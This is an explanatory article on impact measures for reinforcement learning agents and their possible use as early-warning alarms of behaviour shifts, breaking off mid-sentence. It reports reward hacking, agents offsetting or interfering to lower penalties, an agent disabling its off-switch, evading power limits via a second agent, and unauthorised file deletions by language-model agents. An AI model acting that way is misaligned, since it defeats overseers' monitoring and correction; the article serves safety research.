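# Impact measures for reinforcement learning agents and their use as early warning of behaviour change

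## What is measured, and what a warning has to do

An impact measure quantifies how much an artificial agent's actions change its environment, or change what anyone can still achieve there, compared with a baseline such as what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Researchers in AI safety designed most of these measures for reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and reward. They meant to subtract the measured impact from the agent's reward, so that the agent would learn to finish its task without causing damage. Related measures quantify how far the agent's own rule for choosing actions has moved since an earlier version.

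Both kinds of number can be recorded repeatedly while an agent trains or acts, and the readings might also serve as an early warning. Agents sometimes change their behaviour abruptly. If the readings jump before such a change, someone watching them could halt training or take the agent offline in time. A measure's success as a penalty doesn't show that its readings will jump beforehand, so this has to be tested.

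### The reinforcement learning loop

At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a number. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π. The policy is usually a neural network, and it gives a probability for each action in each state. An episode is a sequence of these steps from a starting state to an end.

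The agent's aim is a high return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of the rewards from the present moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and the same reward after 17 steps counts for 0.84.

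A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters of the policy network to increase the return. Each adjustment is called a training step, and engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. Murphy notes that the parameters change on a slower time scale than the environment's states. An agent can take thousands of actions between training steps.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the standard definition of the Q-value as the expected discounted reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on.

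$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box across a room. The direct route takes 15 steps and breaks a vase; the route around the vase takes 17. With the discount above, setting off on the direct route has a Q-value of 0.86, and setting off on the detour has one of 0.84. A robot that always takes the action with the higher Q-value will break the vase for a gain of 0.02. The example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which points out that a reward for one task implicitly gives no weight to anything else in the room, so even a tiny advantage can justify major damage. Some impact measures also use Q-values to estimate how well the agent could still pursue other goals after it has acted.

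### KL divergence

To say how far a policy has moved, one needs a number for the difference between two sets of probabilities. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and P₀ over the same outcomes, the formula, as in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

The formula divides each outcome's probability under P by its probability under P₀, takes the logarithm, and averages the results, weighting each outcome by its probability under P. The average is zero when the distributions agree and grows as P puts more weight on outcomes that were unlikely under P₀.

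If an old policy goes left or right with equal probability and a new one goes left 90% of the time, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.37 (using natural logarithms), while that of the old from the new is 0.51. A true distance would be the same in both directions, so Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the common phrase "KL distance" as a colloquialism.

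A policy has a separate set of action probabilities for every state, so comparing two policies takes one more step. *Catastrophic Goodhart* uses the ordinary convention, which averages the divergence over the states that the new policy actually visits:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{s \text{ visited by } \pi}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi_0(s))\right]$$

That average can hide important changes. If the change from even odds to nine in ten happens in only one of ten thousand visited states, the average is 0.00004, however much depends on that state. Changes in states the new policy never reaches add nothing to the average.

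KL divergence, too, is used in this field mostly as a penalty. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to tune chat models to people's preferences. According to Lambert's book, most implementations as of 2026 include a penalty on KL divergence from a fixed reference policy.

### Three things that can change

The environment, the policy, and the behaviour that people care about can each change without the others. They are easy to confuse because they often change together.

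When a robot moves from an empty corridor into a china shop, any sensible impact measure will rise sharply, even if the robot's policy is frozen. Retraining the robot to pass a pillar on the left instead of the right changes its policy a lot, but the room ends up in the same state as before. Nobody would call either case a change in the kind of thing the robot does.

States and parameters are quantities inside the loop that a computer can log, but behaviour is a description that people give of whole episodes. It therefore needs its own definition, such as "the robot breaks a vase in more than half of its test episodes". A behaviour shift is then a sudden change by that definition. The definition has to be independent of the measure that is supposed to predict the shift. If a shift is defined as a jump in impact, impact will jump at every shift by definition, which is no evidence that it can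 predict them.

A traffic simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) illustrates how a behaviour shift for the worse can lower an impact reading. The agent controlled cars joining a highway from an on-ramp. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there, which kept the far more numerous highway cars moving fast but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a flaw in the reward while failing the intended task. It is also a clear behaviour shift, but an impact measure whose baseline was a stationary car would read close to zero for the larger networks, because their cars just stand still.

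### Three axes along which a shift can happen

A shift in behaviour can occur within one episode, when an agent with a fixed policy reaches a state partway through a task where that policy selects different actions. It can occur over training, when one checkpoint does the task as intended and a slightly later one does not. It can also occur across model sizes without any single agent changing, as in the traffic example, where the small network always merged and the large one always parked.

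Pan and colleagues mostly studied the effect of model size. They paired four simulated environments with nine flawed rewards and varied the number of network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine pairs, the true reward fell as networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly, with a visible change of strategy. They called these sudden drops phase transitions and wrote that there is "little prior warning" of them. They also ran a smaller check of training time on the Atari game Riverraid, where the true reward first rose along with the flawed one and then fell as training continued.

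What a warning would look like depends on the axis. Within an episode, time is measured in actions, and there may be only seconds to intervene. Over training, it is measured in training steps, and an engineer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Across model sizes, the readings come from separately trained networks, so there is no running process to interrupt, and a useful warning would have to come from the small networks before anybody trains the large one. Evidence that a measure gives warning on one of these axes is weak evidence about the other two.

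### From penalty to alarm

The original purpose of impact measures was to stop side effects without listing them. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues observed that there may be too many kinds of "vase" to name: the electrical socket the robot shorts out, the wall it scrapes. Their suggestion was to penalise "change to the environment" in general, and much of the later work is about what that phrase should mean. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea down in its simplest form:

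$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here *u* scores the task, *R* is the impact, and μ sets how much impact matters relative to the task. They wanted *u* to have an upper limit and *R* to have none, so that no gain on the task could outweigh a very large impact. They hoped that a good enough *R* would make even a crude goal safe, so that a powerful AI told to make paperclips would make a few more and otherwise leave the world alone.

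Alignment researchers have since distinguished four ways impact measures might help. A penalty could act as a regulariser, keeping an AI from pursuing extreme plans until it has better evidence of what people value. It could be a safety protocol for training and testing, when developers do not yet trust a system's aims, and be removed before deployment. It could permanently limit the influence of systems with narrow jobs, such as one that only answers questions. Finally, working out what "impact" means may clarify related ideas even if nobody ever uses a penalty. One distinction from that work is between a change in the state of the world and a change in what one is able to do in it.

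Early warning has a different standard of success from a penalty. A penalty succeeds if the trained agent does less damage and still does its job, even if it predicts nothing. An alarm must come early enough before a shift in the agent's behaviour for someone to act. The number of steps between the alarm and the shift is the lead time. False alarms must also be rare, because a team that has halted several healthy runs for nothing will start to ignore the alarm. The two uses may conflict, because training against a measure teaches the agent to keep it low, possibly without reducing the damage, and the measure then makes a poorer alarm.

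An alarm that sounds once a shift has begun detects the shift rather than warning of it. Detection is also useful, and Pan and colleagues proposed it in response to the phase transitions they found. In their task, a detector is given a trusted policy of moderate performance and must determine whether another policy is aberrant, with few false positives. The other policy's behaviour has already formed, so even a fast correct answer is detection.

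In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) scored alarms that follow a change separately from alarms that precede one. In one experiment they interfered with a network's training, for example by freezing some of its layers, and counted an alarm as correct if it came within 5,000 updates after the interference. In another they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on modular addition and tried to anticipate sudden spikes in its training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Here an alarm counted only if it came in the 500 updates before the spike. They chose thresholds on one set of runs and tested them on new ones. A rule based on the jaggedness of the recent loss curve caught all 23 spikes in advance, and one based on the estimated complexity of the curve's recent motion caught 22. The largest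 attention score inside the network, a less common measure, caught only 4 of the spikes.

The two successful rules each raised 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates. Over sixteen test runs of up to 8,000 updates, that rate allows about thirty false alarms, against 23 real spikes. Whether that is "seldom" depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and halting an expensive run does more than saving an extra checkpoint. A loss spike is a much simpler event than a behaviour shift, and loss is not an impact measure, so the result is useful mainly as an example of how to evaluate warnings.

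Whether a signal counts as detection or warning also depends on the event in question. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose number of search-and-read turns per episode became erratic and spiked about 15 training steps before its reward collapsed. Verma advises treating anything above roughly 1.5 times the usual turn count as an alarm, and using the time to save a checkpoint and lower the learning rate. The spike is an early warning of the reward collapse, but it only detects the change in the agent's strategy, because the agent is already behaving erratically by the time the turn count spikes. The evidence is thin, since it comes from four failed runs, two of which Verma lists as having learned nothing, and Verma calibrated the threshold on those same runs.

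In an invented example of the scoring, a team trains the box-carrying robot and tests a checkpoint every ten training steps in a room full of furniture and vases. Their impact measure is the average number of objects out of place at the end of an episode, compared with an episode in which the robot stands still. They fix three rules beforehand. A spike is a reading more than twice the median of the previous five. The behaviour shift occurs at the first checkpoint where the robot breaks a vase in more than half of its test episodes. A spike counts as a warning if the shift follows 20 to 100 training steps later, because the team needs at least 20 steps to react.

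The reading stays near 2 until step 540, when it jumps to 6 because the robot is shoving chairs aside. No vase breaks, and the reading is back at 2 at the next checkpoint. At step 600 it rises to 5 and stays there, because the robot now goes straight through the vases in most episodes. At step 650 it reaches 12 as the robot starts pushing the table too. Only the jump at step 540 is a warning, with a lead time of 60 steps. The rise at step 600 detects the shift as it happens, and the rise at step 650 comes too late to do either. If the reading had also jumped to 6 at steps 200 and 350, with no broken vases in the 100 steps after each, those jumps would have been false alarms, and the team would have had little reason to take the one at step 540 seriously.

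## Measuring what an agent changes in its environment

The team's measure for the box-carrying robot combines a baseline and a deviation measure. The baseline is a robot that stands still. The deviation measure, which turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline state into a number, is a count of displaced objects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the two choices because each produces its own faults. They write the deviation of a state *s* from its baseline *s′* as *d*(*s*; *s′*) and, like Armstrong and Levinstein, subtract a multiple of it from the task reward.

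Two of their examples are a vase and an omelette. A robot can cross a room without breaking the vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, and *d* rises for both. The penalty prevents only the broken vase, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the reward for a slightly shorter walk is less than the penalty for breaking the vase. An alarm based on *d* alone doesn't account for task reward, so it will go off for the eggs too. Whoever reads it has to know what the task required to tell that breaking them was necessary.

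### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. This works when only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, the measure also counts changes the agent didn't cause. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a clock's moving hands. A penalty with this baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent such changes, which researchers call interference. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant to demonstrate this. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, and once the customer eats it, states that contain the dish can no longer be reached. An agent whose only task is to cross the restaurant can lower its penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

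The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal no longer counts against the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein introduced the comparison, imagining a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Later versions usually use an agent that picks a "no-op", an action with no effect, at every step.

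This baseline has a different fault, called offsetting. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline and the robot is penalised for it. Once the robot has collected its reward, it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

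Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing for one step. Each action is therefore counted only once. Rescuing the vase counts as a change when it happens, and the baseline includes the intact vase from then on.

Researchers found these faults by asking what a trained agent would do to lower its penalty. An agent that isn't trained on the reading has no reason to knock sushi off a belt, but the same faults still cause errors in the reading. With the starting-state baseline, the reading rises when a customer eats lunch. With the inaction baseline, one successful rescue keeps the reading high for the rest of the episode, and any later damage has to be detected above that level. The stepwise baseline gives a short pulse for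 each action, which suits a rule that looks for spikes, but in its basic form it misses delayed consequences. If a robot puts a vase on the belt and the vase falls and breaks two steps later, the baseline at that point already includes the broken vase.

The usual fix is an inaction rollout. A simulator runs the world forward from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing, and the measure compares the two futures. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the reading rises when the robot puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues sum the comparison over all later steps, giving more distant steps less weight. The reading rises before the damage occurs, so it can forecast the damage, but it is not yet a warning of a behaviour shift because the robot has already taken the harmful action.

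Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that rollouts also have a weakness. The simulated agent takes its current action and then does nothing. A robot that jumps can't prepare its landing in the rollout, so the measure penalises it for a fall it would have avoided.

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline fails when a task requires the agent to start something and then stop it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna described an agent that leaves the house to go shopping. It has to open the front door, and the wind may then knock things over. Once the door is open, leaving it open becomes the default, so the stepwise measure penalises closing it, the one action that would prevent the damage. Krakovna's 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise baseline, but by 2021 she preferred something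 closer to the original inaction baseline, with a task reward that continues for as long as the vase is intact, so that the agent gains nothing by undoing its own work. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off once the task is finished. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

A car approaching a red light is a worse case for an alarm. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing ahead and the car, once it has accelerated, will keep rolling at constant speed unless it brakes. With rollouts, the stepwise reading jumps when the car accelerates, because doing nothing from then on kills the pedestrian. After that, driving through the red light is the default and reads zero, while braking produces a new spike. The inaction baseline, in which the car never set off, avoids this problem.

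Both kinds of inaction work poorly as baselines in continuous control, because doing nothing is no longer safe. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road will crash if the agent driving it stops acting at any point. The agent would therefore not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but concede that it is hard to define without knowing the task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related baseline from Kosoy, an agent that hands every decision to a human, which is meant for judging performance instead of impact.

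*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline because it does not penalise the same action twice or penalise inaction. For monitoring, the two inaction baselines are more useful together than alone, because the stepwise baseline shows which action made a difference and the cumulative baseline shows whether that difference remains.

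### Unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility

Counting objects out of place requires a list of objects. Most research has looked for deviation measures that need no such list, and has settled on what an agent can still do. The building block is reachability. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

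where *N* is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from *x* to *y*, and the discount γ_r is at most 1. A state five steps away has a reachability of 0.95 if γ_r is 0.99, and a state that no policy can reach has a reachability of 0. When γ_r is exactly 1, reachability records only whether the agent can get there at all.

Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state from the current one:

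$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

The unreachability measure takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action, however small. Breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred, so a robot that has broken one incurs no further penalty for breaking the rest. For the same reason, an alarm based on this measure can't distinguish a small accident from widespread damage.

Relative reachability looks at all states instead of one. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

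$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

Here |*S*| is the number of states. If a room's state consists only of whether each of two vases is whole or broken, there are four states, all reachable while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase makes two of the four unreachable, for a reading of 0.5. Breaking both leaves only one reachable, for a reading of 0.75, so the measure does distinguish breaking one vase from breaking both.

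The measure distinguishes poorly between larger numbers of broken vases. With γ_r equal to 1, breaking *k* vases gives a reading of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, however many the room holds. That is 0.999 for ten vases and barely higher for a hundred. The stepwise baseline makes this worse because it compares each new breakage with a world in which the earlier vases are already broken. A robot that smashes one vase after another therefore produces a spike of 0.5 for the first, 0.25 for the second and only 0.001 for the tenth. The measure may still work as a penalty, because the first vase adds the most, but a monitor would need to rescale it.

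Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, which can have nothing to do with the task. For each of them the agent learns a separate set of Q-values. The penalty that Turner and colleagues define adds up the changes:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \bigl|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|$$

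The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The sum is then divided by a scale, since auxiliary rewards have no natural unit. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so it increases the sum. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one, which nobody has managed to specify.

Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility preservation (AUP), with one auxiliary goal for each state. The largest difference is that AUP uses the absolute value of each change, so it counts gains as well as losses, while relative reachability counts only losses. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. If the designers are about to turn an agent off, doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any goal. Disabling the off-switch is a large gain by comparison, and a measure that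 counts only losses would not penalise it.

Their arithmetic for this case also shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose one auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, γ is 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. Disabling it now is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the Q-value assumes the agent will then pursue the auxiliary goal and disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1. If the baseline were instead a future in which the agent keeps doing nothing and is turned off, the penalty would be 250. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether an impact reading would spike when an agent escapes its controls.

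Reachability and attainable utility both describe the agent's own abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes in passing that these methods protect the agent's options, not other people's. Protecting the agent's options often protects other people's too, since a broken vase is equally useless to everyone. It doesn't when the damage happens far away and has no bearing on anything the agent might want to do, or when the agent keeps its own options and takes away someone else's. An agent can also get round limits on its power by building a second agent whose abilities the measure doesn't count.

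### The gridworld comparisons

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in three small gridworlds in 2018, and added AUP in a revision the following year. Two of the gridworlds were the sushi restaurant and the rescued vase. In the third, the box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable.

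Their agents kept a table of Q-values and trained for 10,000 episodes. Each world had a performance score, hidden from the agent, that reflected what the designer really wanted. For each combination they tried penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and reported the weight with the best hidden score, averaged over 20 random seeds.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
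|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Fails box | Fails box; fails vase if discounted | Fails box |
| Relative reachability | Fails sushi | Fails vase, unless undiscounted and counting losses only | Passes all three |
| Attainable utility | Fails sushi | Fails vase when counting gains and losses; mixed when counting losses only | Passes all three |

The failures closely match the theory. Interference appears with the starting-state baseline, offsetting appears with the inaction baseline, and the unreachability measure doesn't distinguish a stuck box from a moved one under any baseline. The one exception in the relative reachability row also makes sense, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible. A measure that counts only permanent losses is therefore zero, which leaves nothing to offset.

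One of the passes is spurious. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline should have produced interference in the restaurant, but the starting state there is unreachable whatever the agent does. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum of 1 throughout, so it had no effect on behaviour and would be useless as a warning that behaviour had changed.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five worlds, including one where the agent can disable its off-switch. AUP with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and absolute changes got the best outcome in all five. Variants that changed just one of these choices each failed at least one test. The starting-state baseline failed on interference and on the off-switch, the inaction baseline failed on offsetting, and counting only decreases failed on the off-switch. The version without rollouts also failed on the off-switch, for the reason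 shown in the arithmetic above. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough in the box world.

When these results appeared, researchers were mostly arguing about impact measures on paper. The results settled several of those arguments, but they are weak evidence about anything larger. The designers built each world to expose a fault they already had in mind, the agents had a perfect simulator of what would happen if they did nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weights using a score that no real designer would have. Krakovna told AXRP that she had become less keen on the vase test. In its first version, the agent repeatedly put the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again, which suggested to her that the reward was badly designed. Both papers report what trained agents did, but neither examines whether the impact measures' readings rose before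 an agent's behaviour changed.

### Environment drift as a distance between distributions

The measures so far compare one actual state with one baseline state. This comparison is misleading when small disturbances grow. A robot that crosses a courtyard stirs the air, and some weeks later the weather is different from what it would have been. The actual state is then very different from the baseline, though nobody would call the robot's walk a high-impact action. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a penalty of this kind either stops the agent from acting at all or, if its weight is small enough to permit ordinary actions, fails to prevent real damage.

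Their remedy, which they take from Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare the probability of each outcome given what the agent did with its probability under the baseline, averaging both over everything the agent didn't cause. The walk changes which days are rainy but not how likely rain is, so the two distributions barely differ. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reach the same conclusion by arguing that when people talk about side effects, they usually mean effects that someone could have predicted. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that implemented the idea.

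Environment drift, in this sense, is the distance between the distribution of outcomes with the agent and the distribution without it. The KL divergence supplies a number for it:

$$\text{Impact} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{with}} \,\|\, P_{\text{without}})$$

This is the formula from the comparison of policies, but the probabilities now belong to outcomes in the world instead of actions.

Averaging over episodes can hide an agent's interference. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna described a person who walks in and eats the sushi one time in ten. The agent should leave the sushi alone whether or not the person comes. An agent could instead always keep the sushi from the visitor and destroy it at random in one episode out of ten. The sushi would disappear 10% of the time with or without this agent, so the drift would be zero if the outcome is simply whether the sushi is still there. Detecting the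 interference requires comparing matched pairs of episodes with the same visitors, which in a simulator means fixing the random seed. Krakovna could not say how to do this in the real world.

#### The smallest impact that a task requires

A project by an independent researcher in the spring of 2024 turned the KL version into a measure with a useful reference point. Sort the possible outcomes into successes and failures at some task. Let *p* be the probability of success with the agent and *q* the probability without it. Then the impact can't be smaller than

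$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

To see why, imagine the gentlest way to raise the success rate from *q* to *p*. It multiplies the probability of every successful outcome by the same factor, *p*/*q*, and that of every failure by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). Nothing changes within either group. The KL divergence for that change is exactly the expression above. Any agent with the same success rate that also favours some successes over others, or some failures over others, adds to it. The full impact splits into the bound plus two terms that can't be negative:

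$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \text{bound} + p\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_S\|Q_S) + (1-p)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_F\|Q_F)$$

*P* and *Q* are the distributions with and without the agent. The subscripts *S* and *F* indicate successes only and failures only.

Suppose a parcel can end up at any of four doors, and without the robot each is equally likely. The robot's task is to get it to the first door. If the robot makes the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its impact is

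$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.25} + 3\times 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.25} = 0.446$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. The bound for *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.25 is also 0.446, so the task accounts for all of the impact. If the robot makes the probabilities 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 instead, its impact is 0.775, but its success rate stays the same, so a log of success rates would not show the change. The extra 0.330 nats comes from how the robot fails, since every misdelivered parcel now goes to the second door.

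The excess over the bound is a better candidate for an alarm than the impact itself, because impact rises as an agent gets better at its intended task, which is the purpose of training. For example, a robot that improves until it always finds the first door has an impact of ln 4, or 1.386 nats, about three times that of the first robot, but it has no excess.

The excess still does not measure harm, since the second door might belong to a neighbour who takes in parcels or to a thief. The KL divergence also weights outcomes by how likely they are, not by how bad they are. If an agent raises the chance of a disaster from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred and changes nothing else, the impact is only 0.036 nats, less than a tenth of what the first robot produces by delivering parcels properly. But if the agent makes possible an outcome that never happens without it, the divergence is infinite.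 Anyone estimating these probabilities from a few hundred episodes will run into this problem constantly, because the baseline sample often misses rare events.

#### The experiment on small transformers

The same project tried the measure on very small transformers of four sizes, from 18,000 to 402,000 parameters. The models first learned to predict the next number in a random but fairly regular sequence from the previous twenty. In a second phase, each model wrote some of the numbers itself, and training reinforced the model when a later number fell within a chosen set. Each of three such sets defined a separate task.

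The baseline was a set of futures in which the model's outputs were randomised, so that they did not depend on the current sequence. The researcher compared these with futures in which the model responded to that sequence. Inaction was not used as the baseline because a model that writes nothing leaves no sequence to examine. Larger models had more impact.

The researcher then compared each model's impact with the lower bound for its own task and with the bounds for the other two. Impact tended to rise above the bound faster when the bound came from a task the model had not trained on. In principle, someone who knows a model's intended task could therefore notice that it is also doing something else. The comparison did not separate the tasks cleanly, and a companion measure based on entropy (how spread out the outcomes are) identified the training task more reliably.

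Even with randomised outputs the models had fairly high success rates, because training had given them a general preference for numbers that tend to lead to success. That preference is part of the baseline, which matters if the measure is used as a monitor. An agent that came to do the same harmful thing in every situation would show no impact by this method, however much damage it did, whereas a comparison with real inaction would detect it.

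The researcher also asked whether the models' own predictions could replace the true sequence, which would help when no simulator is available. These predictions tended to understate how strongly the models were steering the sequence, and the models' estimates of their own impact were even less accurate. This is probably because the models had kept training on data skewed by their own steering.

The experiment compared finished models and showed that an impact reading can carry information about an agent's goals. It did not follow any model through training or involve a behaviour shift, so we can't tell from it whether the reading changes before behaviour does.

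### Can a measure ignore human values?

Every measure above is meant to work without a description of what people want, which many researchers think is impossible. Krakovna told AXRP that she largely agrees with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, that "you can't have a useful value-agnostic impact measure". The argument is that no measure can be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophe, and still let the AI do useful work, because whether something is a catastrophe depends on what people care about. If people had valued their superiority at board games above all else, a program that beat the world's best Go players would have been a catastrophe, but a physical description of the match would not show that.

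Naiff and Goel repeat an example from Armstrong in which impact is measured by the mass displaced. An AI works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which over a billion years will shift the orbits of the planets. By this measure, killing every human being is trivial in comparison. Lindner and colleagues describe a system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste the plant releases. Some reactions give off oxygen and others give off poison. The penalty favours whichever reaction produces the least waste, even if that waste is toxic. No penalty weight fixes this, because with a high weight the system shuts the plant down, and with a lower one it can still release the poison.

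Supporters of AUP accept that what counts as impact depends on someone's goals, but argue that the worst outcomes come from agents that gain a great deal of power, and that power can be measured without knowing what anybody wants. The success of random auxiliary goals in the gridworlds gives this argument some support, but only for damage that also affects the agent's own options, in worlds with very few objects. This evidence doesn't help with the chemical plant, where an agent could poison a river without gaining or losing any ability that its auxiliary goals involve.

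Other papers build value judgments into the measure. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the structure of baseline and deviation but subtracts from each action's outcome a harm rate defined against a reference action. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests language model agents on office work and counts only the changes that the user didn't authorise. Over 201 tasks and 11 frontier models, such changes occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the requested goal. This count includes a single file deleted unasked but excludes forty file edits made on request. Someone must therefore specify what the user has authorised for every task, though this is much less work than specifying human values.

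The objection is weaker when the measure is used as an alarm. A penalty acts on the agent directly, without anyone checking whether a high reading was deserved, so all the judgement has to be built into the formula. An alarm only calls a person to check. If the reading jumps because the plant is giving off more oxygen, an engineer can look at the gas and go back to work, having lost a few minutes and a little trust in the alarm. Lindner and colleagues suggest a use of this kind, in which a high reading prompts the designer to give feedback instead of automatically reducing the agent's reward. Comparing each reading with a recent level also helps. The slow displacement of the planets adds about the same amount to every reading, so it has little effect on a rule that looks for sudden rises.

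But a person can only correct the alarms that go off, so human review does not help with harms that the measure leaves out or that are small compared with its other readings. Suppose the plant changes from a reaction that releases ten tonnes of oxygen a day to one that releases two tonnes of poison. The reading falls from ten to two, so no engineer comes to check. The hundredfold increase in the risk of disaster, which measures only 0.036 nats, would likewise be lost among the ordinary fluctuations of a robot delivering parcels. For missed harms, the objection therefore applies as strongly to an alarm as to a penalty.

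Someone therefore has to make the value judgements earlier, when deciding what to record. That seems easier than describing everything people want. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree about impact more than they agree about value. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Naiff and Goel propose treating an act as high-impact if it is high-impact by anyone's standards. Penalising an agent under that rule could paralyse it, because almost everything matters to somebody. The rule suits an alarm better, provided each quantity has its own reading. If a plant logs oxygen and each poison separately, it can sound the alarm when any one of them jumps, and the engineer can see which.

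## Measuring how far a policy has moved

A policy distance compares the action probabilities of two versions of an agent. Unlike logging each type of harm separately, it doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which types to look for. It can also register a change before the agent has acted on it, but it doesn't measure the effects of the agent's actions.

### Comparing two policies

The comparison takes four steps: choose a set of states, look up both policies' action probabilities in each state, compute the distance between the two distributions, and combine the distances across states into a single number.

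To build detectors for their flawed-reward experiments, Pan and colleagues compared an unknown policy's action probabilities with those a trusted policy gave for the same states. The unknown policy chose all the actions for several episodes, 5 in the traffic simulation and 32 in a simulated epidemic. They compared the two policies at every tenth step in traffic and at every step in the epidemic. This method covers the situations that the unknown policy actually gets into. However, the trusted policy might never reach some of them, and a network's output in unfamiliar states is a poor standard. A fixed set of test states makes checkpoints easier to compare, but it misses whatever a new policy does in states outside the set.

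KL divergence is awkward here because it is infinite when the new policy sometimes takes an action that the old one never takes, and one infinite reading ruins an average. Two alternatives have an upper limit and give the same answer in both directions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with *M*, the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

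It runs from 0 to ln 2, or 0.693. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities. Pan and colleagues use its square, which runs from 0 to 1:

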